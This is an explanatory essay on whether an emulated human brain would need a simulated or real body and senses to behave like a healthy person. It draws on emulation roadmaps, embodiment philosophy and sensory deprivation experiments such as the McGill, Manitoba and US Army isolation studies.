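# Whether an emulated brain needs a human-like body and senses to behave like a healthy person

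## What is an emulated brain, and what would stand in for its body?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. People often call this "mind uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain. In May 2026, the Allen Institute wrote in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that a human emulation was "likely a few decades away". Researchers have basic models that include nearly all the neurons of a roundworm and of a fruit fly, but only single brain regions of the mouse.

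Nerves bring a living brain signals from the eyes, skin, muscles and gut, the blood brings it hormones and sugar, and its commands move the body, which changes what the brain senses next. A brain scan captures none of this, so whoever runs a model of the brain has to supply a substitute for the body or do without one. That choice may affect how the emulated person thinks, feels and acts.

### From a scan to a running model

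Much of the later work on brain emulation starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written after a 2007 workshop. It divides the task into scanning, translation and simulation. For the scan, technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice, which destroys the brain. Workshop participants roughly agreed that the images would have to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. In translation, software aligns the slices, follows each neuron from one slice to the next, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another) and estimates the numbers that govern how each cell and junction responds. The simulation then steps the whole model forward in time, updating each part by its own local rule.

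None of this requires understanding why the brain is wired as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a complete inventory of the brain's small parts, plus the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, is enough to produce its large-scale behaviour. This depends on what they call scale separation, which means that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which the finer workings stop mattering for behaviour. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

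A wiring diagram also does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats recordings of activity in living brains as a requirement equal to mapping and modelling. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *How close are we to building a digital copy* (University of Warwick, September 2026) describes mapping every synapse in a human brain as far beyond what is technically and economically feasible at present.

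Size is less of an obstacle. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. But the simulation was not a copy of any person's brain, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it would really have.

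### Copying causes as well as outputs

In this field, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

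Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x(t) stand for the complete state of a brain at time t, including which neurons are firing and how strong each synapse is. Let I stand for the input that reaches the brain from outside, and O(t) for its output, which in a living person means mostly commands to muscles and glands. Then:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

The brain's next state depends on its present state and its input, according to a rule f, and its output depends on its present state, according to another rule g. A second system simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same series of inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if it does all this and its internal rule is the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

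Taken literally, this is too strict for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until the two histories have nothing in common, and even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation will still diverge from the original, but only into behaviour that the original might equally well have shown. A difference between the two is therefore not in itself evidence of a fault in the emulation.

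In the equation, I includes the brain's input from the body, such as touch, balance, the stretch of a muscle, a full stomach and the level of sugar in the blood. Engineers could get f exactly right and still see the model behave as the original never had, if they gave it none of the signals the original received from its body. It would still be a perfect emulation by the definition, which compares the two systems only under the same inputs.

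The effects of abnormal input would also build up. Each brain state depends on the one before it, and synapses strengthen or weaken with use, so a month of abnormal signals could leave the brain changed even after normal signals were restored. Playing back a recording of ordinary sensations would not be enough either. A living brain's output moves the body, and that movement changes the next input, which engineers call a closed loop. A recording would not respond to movement, so it would be wrong as soon as the emulated person turned their head.

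### A body in software, or a robot

To close that loop, Sandberg and Bostrom propose a system with three parts. The brain emulator runs the brain and closely linked processes such as brain chemistry. The body simulator models the body and its internal condition, turns motor signals into movement, and sends sensory signals back. The environment simulator models the body's surroundings.

Suppose the emulated person reaches for a cup. The brain emulator sends the signals that would have travelled to the arm. The body simulator calculates which muscles contract and where the hand goes, and the environment simulator calculates when the fingers meet the cup and how hard the cup pushes back. The body simulator converts those forces into the signals that real skin would have sent. It also has to generate proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are, from its own record of how far each muscle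 and tendon has stretched, because the environment doesn't supply this information. The brain emulator receives all these signals as input, and the next step begins.

The alternative is a physical body, either a robot or a biological body with an interface to its nerves. The body simulator then only has to translate between neural activity and the hardware, and the real world replaces the environment simulator. The computer running the emulation need not be inside the body. With a robot, engineers don't have to model the world, but the emulation has to run in real time. This could be a problem for early emulations, which may run slower than living brains if computing power is scarce. A virtual environment could be slowed down to match them.

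Anyone building an emulation has to decide how much of the body to include. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. They call this assumption brain-centredness.

The spinal cord is the clearest example of a body part that an emulation may need as well as the brain. Its neurons learn, and they hold some of a person's trained control over movement, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. An emulation given a standard cord might adapt to it, but Sandberg and Bostrom reckon that this could take as long as rehabilitation after an injury, with the simulated body more or less paralysed for months of subjective time. Scanning the person's own cord as well would add little work, since it has about one neuron for every ten thousand in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect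 to need a model of the chemical environment that the body provides, including nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals.

Some philosophers would draw the boundary of the emulated system much further out. On embodied views of the mind, bodily regulation and action are part of what a mind consists of. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a paper that defends the possibility of conscious simulations, accepts that if those views are right, the whole system of agent, body and world has to be copied. That makes the job bigger but not impossible. The argument concerns consciousness, but it matters for behaviour too, because engineers would have to get the body itself right, not just the inputs it provides.

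Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulated body adequate if it gives the emulation enough information, of the right kind, to function and act. They call it convincing if it feels nearly or completely indistinguishable from the original body to the emulated person. Similarly, an adequate environment provides enough input and interaction for observers to assess the emulation, and a convincing one is hard to tell from reality. A convincing simulation need not be accurate, since people overlook large distortions. In one study Sandberg and Bostrom cite, observers accepted a 20 per cent change in the length of an object when they were not attending to it, and a 3 per cent change when they were.

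"Adequate" is the vaguer word because it doesn't specify what the simulation must be adequate for. Surroundings that are adequate for testing someone's reactions for an afternoon could still be miserable to live in for a year. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that early emulations need only adequate bodies and surroundings, and that convincing surroundings might become necessary only for keeping an emulated human or other mammal mentally well over a long period, which is the case that matters for healthy behaviour.

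### What "behaves like a healthy person" could mean

Imprecise claims of success have already caused problems. In March 2026, viral posts described a demonstration by the company Eon Systems as a "fruit fly upload". Carboncopies responded by calling for careful definitions and stated criteria of success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*.

Sandberg and Bostrom had offered a ladder of such criteria in 2008, and three of its rungs concern the behaviour of a whole person. At level 4 the emulation shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species and can learn as its members do. At level 5 it is recognisably one individual: its activity resembles that of the scanned brain more than that of any other, and it keeps most of that person's memories and skills. At level 6a it can fill a social role, for instance by doing all the tasks of a normally human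 job. In the limiting case, people who knew the original cannot tell whether the replies they get come from the person or the emulation. (Whether the emulation is conscious, and whether it really is the same person, are levels 6b and 6c. One can judge behaviour without settling either.)

None of these levels requires the emulation to be healthy. Panic and despair are typical of the species, so they are compatible with level 4. A prisoner who starts to hallucinate in solitary confinement still resembles himself more than he resembles anyone else, which is enough for level 5. Level 6a doesn't require health either, since many people hold down a job while seriously depressed. An emulation confined to text might satisfy level 6a among acquaintances who only ever exchanged emails with the original.

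A usable definition of healthy behaviour adds a clinical requirement to level 5. The emulation should behave within the original person's normal range, without clinical impairment of perception, thought, mood or action. The definition allows a range because a person's behaviour varies from week to week. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar allowance in tests of simulated neural activity, where a model's error may be as large as a real brain's variation between repeated trials. The range is specific to the individual, so the emulation of a lifelong recluse does not have to be sociable.

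With that definition in hand, "does it need a body?" separates into three questions whose answers may well differ.

One question is whether an emulation would run at all without a body. It would in a trivial sense, since a computer can apply f with every input set to zero. A living brain cut off from its body dies for lack of blood, but a programmer could hold the model's oxygen and glucose at normal values and send it no nerve signals. It is uncertain whether the model would then show the activity of a waking or sleeping brain, which is level 3 on the ladder, or something with no counterpart in ordinary life. Sandberg and Bostrom think simulated bodies and worlds are unnecessary in themselves, except where the brain needs them to keep working in the short term. That exception is large, and they do not say how much it covers.

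Staying healthy for months is harder, and Sandberg and Bostrom consider a body and communication important for it, especially for human minds. They cite experiments in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. An emulation could pass every test in its first hour and be unwell by the end of the week, so a successful launch would be weak evidence about its health.

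A person's character can also change while they remain healthy. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether a generic working body would be enough to preserve identity, or whether engineers would have to reproduce the original person's build and biochemistry. Those who favor reproducing the original body point out that learned movements fit particular limbs and that hormones affect temperament. Their opponents reply that people who lose limbs or organs, or hear through cochlear implants, keep their memories and personalities. The equation is consistent with both views. The scan captures the person's character in x at one moment, but x keeps changing under the influence of I, and a new body would alter I slightly at every step of the emulation. Any change in character would have to be compared with how the original person would have changed over the same years.

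## Is the body part of the mind or only a source of signals to it?

Philosophers disagree about whether the body is part of the mind or only sends signals to it. If it only sends signals, engineers have an easier task, because they could replace it with anything that sends the same signals. A short argument seems to show that such a replacement is possible.

### The same-signals argument

An emulation will give the same outputs as the living brain it copies if it starts in the same state, follows the same rules f and g, and receives the same inputs at every moment. At the first step, both have the same state and input, so they give the same output and move to the same next state. The same reasoning applies to each later step for as long as the inputs match. It doesn't matter whether a stomach, a robot or a body simulator produced those inputs.

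The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used a version of this argument against the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Damasio suspected that a brain fed imitations of bodily signals would have "some mind" but, on Shapiro's reading, not a normal one. Shapiro asked what would explain the difference if the inputs were exactly the same. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) defend Damasio by arguing that identical inputs do not guarantee identical states, because the brain generates much of its own activity and is so sensitive to its starting state that inputs influence what it does next without determining it.

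This answer fails against the argument as stated, because two systems that start in exactly the same state and follow the same deterministic rule cannot diverge under the same inputs, however chaotic they are. But real brains involve chance, nobody could copy a brain's state exactly, and the emulation would not follow exactly the same rule as the brain. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) notes that a digital computer has to advance the model in separate time steps and store each quantity with limited precision, and that numerical accuracy can have a large effect on how the network behaves.

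A realistic version of the argument therefore concludes only that if the emulation's starting state, rules and inputs are close enough to the original's, it will behave as the original might have, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard. The emulation will still drift from the original, but this is not evidence that the body matters, because two excellent copies of a brain in two excellent copies of a living body would also drift apart.

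Thompson and Cosmelli's better point is that most of the brain's inputs are consequences of what it has just done. A recording of the original brain's inputs would therefore not be enough. The simulated body has to respond correctly to whatever signals the emulated brain sends it.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* defines two states of a system as equivalent if they would lead to the same outputs under every possible series of future inputs. Applied to bodies, this definition makes a simulated body equivalent to a real one, from the brain's side, if every possible series of commands to muscles and glands would bring back the same signals from both. The two bodies could meet this condition while having nothing else in common. The condition is very demanding, and a body simulator would probably only approximate it.

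The argument also doesn't settle which inputs a brain needs, or what happens when they differ from the usual ones. People can accept it whether they think a camera and a microphone would be enough or think an emulation would stop functioning normally without a simulated gut.

### Enactivism and the sensorimotor account

The best-known opponents of the signals-only view are the enactivists, whose approach Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactivists hold that cognition is the work of beings that, in the words of *Making sense of sense making*, "actively generate and sustain themselves" and so create their own meanings and values. For instance, food matters to an animal because the animal has to eat to stay alive. Thompson and Cosmelli extend this to consciousness, which they describe as a process by which a whole organism regulates its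 own life while dealing with its surroundings. They see perception, emotion, memory and even dreaming as forms of self-regulation that depend directly on the living body.

The sensorimotor account, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë published in 2001, is narrower. They hold that perceiving consists in knowing, without having to think about it, how sensations will change as one moves. *Pressing the Flesh* (Clark, 2008) explains one of their examples. When a person looks at the middle of a long horizontal line and then raises their eyes above it, the line's image on the retina changes its curvature, because the retina is curved. If they instead move their gaze along the line, the image stays the same, because every stretch of a straight line is alike. According to O'Regan and Noë, seeing the line as straight and horizontal consists partly in knowing both patterns.

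The change in curvature depends on having a round eye, but the unchanging image would occur even in an eye with a corrugated retina. So some of what a person knows about seeing is specific to the human body, and some of it would hold for any eye that moves. Noë emphasised the role of the human body in a 2004 book that Clark quotes: "To perceive like us, it follows, you must have a body like ours." Shapiro similarly argued that people judge distance partly by moving their heads, which makes nearby things shift more than distant ones, and that these movements are part of seeing and not just an aid to it.

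If this account is right, an emulation needs eyes that move and distort images as human eyes do. A body simulator could supply these, since the bending of a line on a curved retina is simple geometry, and the scan would already have copied the matching knowledge from the original brain. The account predicts that if engineers wired a flat camera straight to the optic nerve, lines would no longer bend when the emulated person expected them to, and that person would have to learn to see again, at least in part.

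Clark is not convinced that this makes the body part of perception in general. The example may show only how human brains happen to store information about straight lines. Clark adds that accounts of this kind can be based on what a person is disposed to do as well as what they actually do, which would allow a paralysed person to have normal visual experience. If so, an emulation could also keep the skills of seeing for some time without a working body, though we cannot settle how long through philosophy.

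### A vat that turns into a body

Thompson and Cosmelli's main argument starts from the brain in a vat, a thought experiment in which a supercomputer stimulates the nerves of a living brain floating in nutrients. Philosophers usually assume that such a brain could have the same experiences as a person with a body. Thompson and Cosmelli ask what the vat would have to do to make that possible. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010) gives the physiology in more detail.

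The vat must first keep the brain alive. The brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Blood flow to each region rises and falls with the activity of its neurons, so a pump running at a fixed rate would not be enough. The brain also raises its own supply of sugar by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, and the cortisol then affects the brain. A working vat would have to meet the brain's needs from moment to moment, and the brain would have to be able to control it.

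The brain also needs something to sense. The equipment would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the scene, update the picture whenever the brain tried to move its eyes, and do all this without upsetting the chemistry that keeps the brain alive. Thompson and Cosmelli, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think that even the fastest computer could not calculate these signals, and that no memory could hold a prepared answer for every possible movement. They conclude that the brain would need real sense organs and muscles, perhaps artificial but not virtual.

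By this point the vat regulates itself, senses its surroundings and acts on them. Thompson and Cosmelli call it a surrogate body, and they propose as a default hypothesis that any vat that worked would be one. It would only have to resemble a human body in its functional organisation, so it would not have to be made of flesh.

Linssen and Lemmens (2016) observe in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that an emulated brain no longer needs oxygen or nutrients. But it would still need signals from the body. Cortisol, for example, helps to supply fuel but also acts on receptors in the brain, so the body simulator would have to raise and lower it as a living body would.

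The argument that an emulation needs physical sense organs also weakens. It depends on a judgement about computing power, so it wouldn't apply to a body simulator that produced the right signals in time. Programmers can also slow an emulation down until the body simulator catches up, which they can't do with a living brain.

Thompson and Cosmelli show that a brain needs more than a fluid bath and electrodes, but not that the rest has to be biological. The remaining part of the surrogate-body argument is close to the design Sandberg and Bostrom had already proposed, in which a brain emulator and a body simulator run in a closed loop.

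Their evidence does suggest that simplifying the body is risky. Cosmelli and Thompson describe models of feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which the nervous system's commands are partly random and the muscles respond slowly, in a way that depends on their recent activity. Good feeding comes from the two working together, and the modelers judged that the body's computing capability rivals the nervous system's. A faithful copy of the slug's nervous system might therefore send normal commands and still feed badly if its simulated muscles were too simple. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* has a starker example, a dead trout that surges upstream because swirling water from behind a rock bends its body in the right way.

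### Causes and parts

Many philosophers would accept all of this physiology and still deny that the body is part of the mind. Ned Block holds that moving and having a body cause people's perceptual experiences, but that the experiences themselves depend directly only on brain activity. He would expect the same experience from the same brain activity however it came about, even through a chance arrangement of particles. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make a similar objection to the idea that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind. They argue that something can constantly influence a mental process without being part of it.

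Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody has a clear test for telling causes from parts in a system as interconnected as the brain. They think it is impossible in a living creature to run an obvious test, which is to remove the body, hold everything in the brain constant, and see what is left. Their reason is that any change in the activity of neurons also changes blood flow and chemistry, which then affect the neurons.

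In an emulation, a programmer could do something like that test by freezing the simulated cortisol and leaving the neurons running. Cosmelli and Thompson would presumably expect the brain's activity to change soon afterwards. The same-signals argument is consistent with that, since the inputs would be different.

Whether the body is part of the mind or only a source of signals to it makes no difference to behaviour. If an emulated person becomes listless when their simulated cortisol stops varying, they will be just as listless whether cortisol was part of their mood or only a cause of it. Engineers would have to simulate the variation either way.

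Clark's position falls between the two camps. Clark finds it plausible that action is part of perceiving space, since it is hard to imagine hearing a sound on one's left without having any idea which way to turn. For thought more generally, Clark describes a view called extended functionalism, in which a mental process is defined by how its states lead from one to the next, and the body and the outside world can carry out some of the steps.

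Clark's evidence includes an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, who asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen and tracked their eye movements. People looked back at the pattern far more often than one might expect, often both before and after picking up a block. When a computer changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere, they usually didn't notice, even if they had looked at that block many times. They seemed to take in either a block's colour or its position at a glance, and to look again when they needed the other. When the researchers varied the demands of the task, people changed how much they remembered and how much they looked.

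An emulated person whose eyes could not move could not work this way and would have to remember more. They might then seem impaired on memory tests even if the model of their brain was perfect.

Extended functionalism does not require a human body, however. Clark imagines an accountant, Ada, who works through long tables of figures by jotting down intermediate results and looking back at them, and a snake-like creature on a touch screen, whose wriggles produce symbols it can later read. If the creature goes through the same steps as Ada, Clark sees no reason to say that their thinking differs in kind just because their bodies do. Clark tentatively suggests that a body is whatever plays a certain role in such a system. By that definition, a good body simulator would give an emulation a body in the full sense of the word.

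### What writers on uploading conclude

Linssen and Lemmens argue that the body is part of the mind. They point out that maps of the body and senses occur throughout the brain, including in planning areas, and that areas for seeing also take part in imagining and directing attention. So there is no separate thinking part that engineers could copy on its own. They conclude that even for an uploaded person "a body (human-like or otherwise) would remain a necessity".

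The anatomy suggests that people cannot think without the brain regions that handle the body, but this does not show that an emulation needs a body. A whole brain emulation would include those regions, since it copies the entire brain. Only evidence about brains that have lost their input can show whether those regions would keep working properly without a body.

Linssen and Lemmens allow a non-human body because they expect the brain to adapt to new bodies much as it adapts to tools and remote-controlled robots. But they note that delays, or a mismatch between what one sees and feels, can spoil the sense of being present in the new body. They also mention virtual snake and crow bodies, though these animals rely on movement circuits that the human nervous system lacks. Engineers might be able to add such circuits, but Linssen and Lemmens call this speculative.

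In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) calls the need for a body "a small roadblock at most". Mandelbaum grants that if the mind is embodied, a brain in a vat would not be enough for cognition, but argues that this restricts only the surroundings in which an emulation has to run. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could surely add some senses, some means of acting and some objects to act on.

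A wiring diagram of the brain leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other substances that change how neurons respond. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, these substances influence every neuron and synapse. Mandelbaum fears that an emulation built from the wiring alone might have no feelings, and therefore no desires. It would then have no reason to do anything, and perhaps could not even have beliefs, if having beliefs requires desires. Mandelbaum describes such emulations as giant calculators that nobody would know how to control.

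This stark prediction about behaviour applies to an emulation that leaves the chemistry out. A whole brain emulation, in the sense used here, reproduces the causes of behaviour, so it would have to include this chemistry wherever it affects what neurons do. That could make the project far harder, as Mandelbaum says.

Mandelbaum may also have underestimated the roadblock. The list of missing chemicals includes steroids from the adrenal glands and the sex organs, and simulating only senses, limbs and some objects to handle would not supply them. If Mandelbaum is right that hormones matter this much to motivation, then getting the brain chemistry right depends partly on the body simulator.

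Cappuccio (2017) argues in *Mind-upload* that the main problem with uploading is that its believers treat a mind as an abstract pattern but still assume they can pick out one particular mind and count it. A pattern can exist in many copies at once, whereas a living body is one thing in one place. Cappuccio thinks critics have been wrong to concentrate on whether a mind is a kind of computation, and that even the question of machine consciousness is secondary. This objection bears on whether the emulation is the same person as the original, but gives no reason to expect the emulation to act differently. The problem would arise even if two copies behaved exactly alike.

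### Does a good simulated body still leave a difference in behaviour?

Many of the boldest claims in this debate are about consciousness and have less bearing on behaviour than they seem to. Thompson and Cosmelli compare a brain without a body to a stomach without a body. They argue that the stomach would not be digesting anything even if it went through all its usual internal states, and that the brain would likewise not be experiencing anything. But in this comparison, the brain still goes through its usual states. By the state equation, its outputs would then also be the usual ones, so it would send the same commands to the speech muscles whether or not it felt anything.

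The same holds for the view that consciousness may depend on the biology of living cells, such as their metabolism and membranes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* attributes this view to the neuroscientist Anil Seth. If it is correct, a digital emulation that lacked the necessary biology might not be conscious, but it could still talk and act like the person it copied. The paper gives a simple example of two machines that behave identically but work differently inside. One has two memory registers that keep updating each other, and the other looks up the right output for every possible history of inputs. Only the first has registers that an experimenter could alter to change what happens next, and according to some theories of consciousness, that kind of difference is crucial.

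Suppose a body simulator sends the right signals to every nerve and into the simulated blood, and responds to the brain's commands as well as a living body would. None of the arguments above then gives a good reason to expect the emulated person to behave abnormally. Sensations change with movement in the familiar way, as the sensorimotor account requires. The simulated body also meets Thompson and Cosmelli's requirements for a surrogate body, except that it is virtual. They objected to virtual bodies on the grounds that nobody could compute the signals, but here we are assuming that the simulator does.

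Enactivism comes closest to an exception, because it holds that things have value for a creature because it has to keep itself alive. If so, hunger might not matter in the same way to an emulated person who could not starve. But simulated hunger would still have its usual effects on the brain and would still lead that person to eat. They might skip more meals once they understood their situation, but the original person would probably do the same on learning that food had become optional, so the change would not be a symptom of lacking a body.

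The views disagree about bodies that work well but are not human. Shapiro and Noë would expect a person in such a body to perceive differently, while Clark allows that a creature with the body of a snake could think like an accountant. But Clark's creature is already skilled at using its body. An emulated accountant given a snake's body would have a brain that had spent decades controlling hands, and would have to relearn basic tasks such as writing down a number.

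## What happens to an adult brain that gets little or no input?

The same-signals argument does not apply to an emulation that receives much less input than its original did. Nobody has cut off every input to a healthy adult's brain, but in the 1950s and 1960s psychologists removed as much sensation as they safely could from hundreds of volunteers. Evidence about more complete isolation comes from animals and from surgery for epilepsy.

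### Days in a quiet room

In 1951 Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal began paying students to stay idle with little to see, hear or touch. The best-known report, by William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott in 1954, describes 22 young men. Each lay on a bed in a soundproofed cubicle, wearing cardboard cuffs that reached past the fingertips and goggles that let in light but no shapes. A steady hum covered other sounds. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, some students quit after one day despite the $20 wage, and others lasted six days.

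The students could not concentrate, became irritable and did badly at anagrams, arithmetic and tests of verbal fluency. Zubek (1972), in *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, reports that about two-thirds of them also hallucinated lights or geometric shapes, and the rest hallucinated more complex images, including whole scenes. One student saw a giant set of false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and two felt that a second body was lying beside them. When they came out, walls seemed to bulge and people to shrink and grow.

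Laboratories in several countries looked for the distortions reported after release and did not find them. John Zubek, who ran the longest experiments of this kind at the University of Manitoba, saw none even after 14 days and could not explain why his results differed.

How many people hallucinate when deprived of input depends on how hallucination is defined. When one team kept 71 people in darkness and silence for three days, 74 per cent reported seeing lights, spots, patterns or objects. The figure fell to 23 per cent when the team counted only images that people could not control, and to 2 per cent when the images also had to seem real, at least at first. Vivid imagery is therefore common in deprived people, but few mistake it for reality. The 2 per cent figure is the most relevant one for an emulation that is supposed to behave like a healthy person.

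In the largest controlled experiment, the US Army put each of 176 soldiers, chosen at random from 401 volunteers, alone in a dark, almost soundproof cubicle for four days (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*). An equal number of volunteers lived normally on the base as controls. The isolated men did worse on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, such as listening for a faint signal. Afterwards, most of them rated the experience unpleasant but not terrifying. In the first and larger set of runs, their average stress score was 50, against 24 for the controls. On that scale, "indifferent" scores 48, "timid" 57 and "frightened" 83.

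Even so, 37 per cent of the isolated soldiers asked to leave early, mostly because they were bored and restless. About a third of volunteers also dropped out of the Manitoba experiments, regardless of how long they were supposed to stay. The people who suffer most tend to leave, so the published averages probably understate the effects. An emulated person could not leave unless somebody had given them a way to ask.

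In the Manitoba studies of one to two weeks of deprivation, Zubek's group compared darkness and silence with diffuse light and constant noise. After a week of light and noise, volunteers did worse at arithmetic, abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and spatial tasks, though they could still repeat strings of digits. After a week of darkness and silence, volunteers given the same kind of tests did worse only at remembering and recognising nonsense syllables.

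Zubek's group also recorded the alpha rhythm, an electrical wave of roughly ten cycles per second that is strongest at the back of the head when a person rests with closed eyes. The rhythm slowed as deprivation went on, by 0.26 to 3.56 cycles per second after 14 days of diffuse light and noise, and some abnormality remained ten days after release. The men also had trouble getting back to studying or doing much else, for three and a half days on average and eight at most. Those whose rhythm had slowed most tended to stay unmotivated longest. These lasting effects are the best evidence from these experiments that deprivation can leave a healthy adult temporarily unwell after normal input returns.

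Sandberg and Bostrom support their claim of deficits within days with a 1966 paper by Zubek and MacNeill on the effects of immobilisation. Other Manitoba experiments suggest that movement matters a great deal. A week of diffuse light and noise slowed volunteers' alpha rhythm by 1.21 cycles per second. Volunteers who also exercised regularly had a slowing of only 0.60 and almost none of the usual problems with thinking and coordination. When the researchers also kept volunteers completely still during the day, the slowing increased, and the volunteers became worse at judging depth and the true size of objects. Neither immobility nor light and noise had that effect alone.

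An emulated person with poor eyesight and hearing might therefore stay well longer if they had a simulated body they could exercise. But exercise also changes touch, balance, breathing and blood chemistry, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

### How much came from expectation?

Most volunteers knew they were taking part in something strange and possibly dangerous. In *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects*, Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested whether this knowledge alone could produce the symptoms. They put 20 male students, one at a time, in an ordinary lit room for four hours. Each had a sandwich, iced water, two comfortable chairs and a stack of numbers to add up if he felt like it. He could walk about and hear birds, cars and voices outside.

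An experimenter in a white coat took the medical histories of ten of the students beside a tray labelled "Emergency Tray". These students signed a form releasing the hospital from liability and learned that a red button would set off an alarm and get them out. The experimenter wore ordinary clothes to meet the other ten and told them they were a control group. They could knock on the window if they wanted to leave.

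The students with the panic button became restless, complained, and reported that the walls were wavering or objects on the desk were moving. One pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as one of his reasons. Their results were worse than the control group's on 13 of 14 measures that earlier researchers had used to detect sensory deprivation. Only six of those differences were significant by the experimenters' lenient standard, but a combined test gave a probability of one in a thousand that chance would produce such a consistent pattern.

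Orne and Scheibe showed that expectation could produce symptoms similar to those of deprivation, so an experiment that frightens its volunteers cannot separate the two effects. They did not conclude that deprivation has no effect, since they had not deprived anyone of sensory input. The problem persisted after the 1960s. Mind Hacks' *hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a study in which people reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after 15 minutes of deprivation, especially if they were already prone to hallucinate. The researchers had given them a panic button, which may itself have led them to expect symptoms.

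But expectation cannot explain everything. Zubek points out that the McGill team and its students had not expected hallucinations. Myers and colleagues also tested the role of expectation by asking 120 other soldiers to spend half an hour in the cubicles and predict how four days there would affect them. The soldiers predicted the general mood almost exactly. But across 23 specific areas, such as memory, worry and changes in how the body felt, they were right about five and flatly wrong about eight. The isolated men were similar to these soldiers, so they could hardly have been acting out effects that the soldiers did not expect.

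In a flotation tank, a person floats in warm, salty water in a dark, quiet room, usually for about an hour, and expects to relax rather than panic. In 2018, Justin Feinstein and colleagues gave a single hour-long session to 50 people with anxiety or stress-related disorders, who reported much less anxiety afterwards, but the trial had no randomly assigned comparison group. In 2024, McKenna Garland and colleagues randomly assigned 75 anxious or depressed people to six sessions of either floating or resting in a reclining chair, and found no serious harm from floating. People already widely regarded restricted stimulation as beneficial by 1991, which is why Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill thought Orne and Scheibe's experiment worth revisiting in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*.

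These trials don't contradict the older experiments, because a float lasts an hour rather than four days and floaters can get out whenever they like. The tank also removes much of the input from the outside world but not interoception, and many floaters notice their heartbeat and breathing more than usual. For an emulation, the trials suggest that a few minutes with little input need not be distressing if the person knows what is happening and when it will end. Someone who woke up in silence without warning might react more like the students with the panic button.

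### How a deprived brain makes its own images

Neurons adjust their sensitivity to keep their long-run activity near a preferred level, a process called homeostatic plasticity. A simple model shows how this could produce images from nothing. Let r be a neuron's firing rate, s the input it gets from the senses, n the background input it gets from other neurons, and g its sensitivity, or gain:

r = g × (s + n)

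Suppose that g is 0.5, s is 9 and n is 1. The neuron then fires 5 times a second, which we can take as its preferred rate. If the eyes fail, s drops to 0 and the neuron fires only once every two seconds. One simple scaling rule multiplies the gain by the ratio of the preferred rate to the actual rate:

new g = old g × (preferred r / actual r)

The ratio is 5 divided by 0.5, or 10, so the gain rises from 0.5 to 5. The neuron again fires 5 times a second, but now entirely in response to other neurons. Any brain area it signals will receive as much activity from it as when the eyes worked.

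Real neurons probably can't compensate that fully. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues used a drug to silence young rat neurons in a dish for two days, and their responses to each packet of chemical signal roughly doubled. In the model, doubling the gain to 1 would bring the blind neuron back to only one spike a second. But a burst of background activity that raised n to 5 would now make it fire 5 times a second, as often as a real sight once did. The effect also occurs in adult animals. In 2013 Tara Keck and colleagues destroyed the retinas of adult mice and found that activity in the visual cortex fell, then climbed over the next two days as synapses strengthened.

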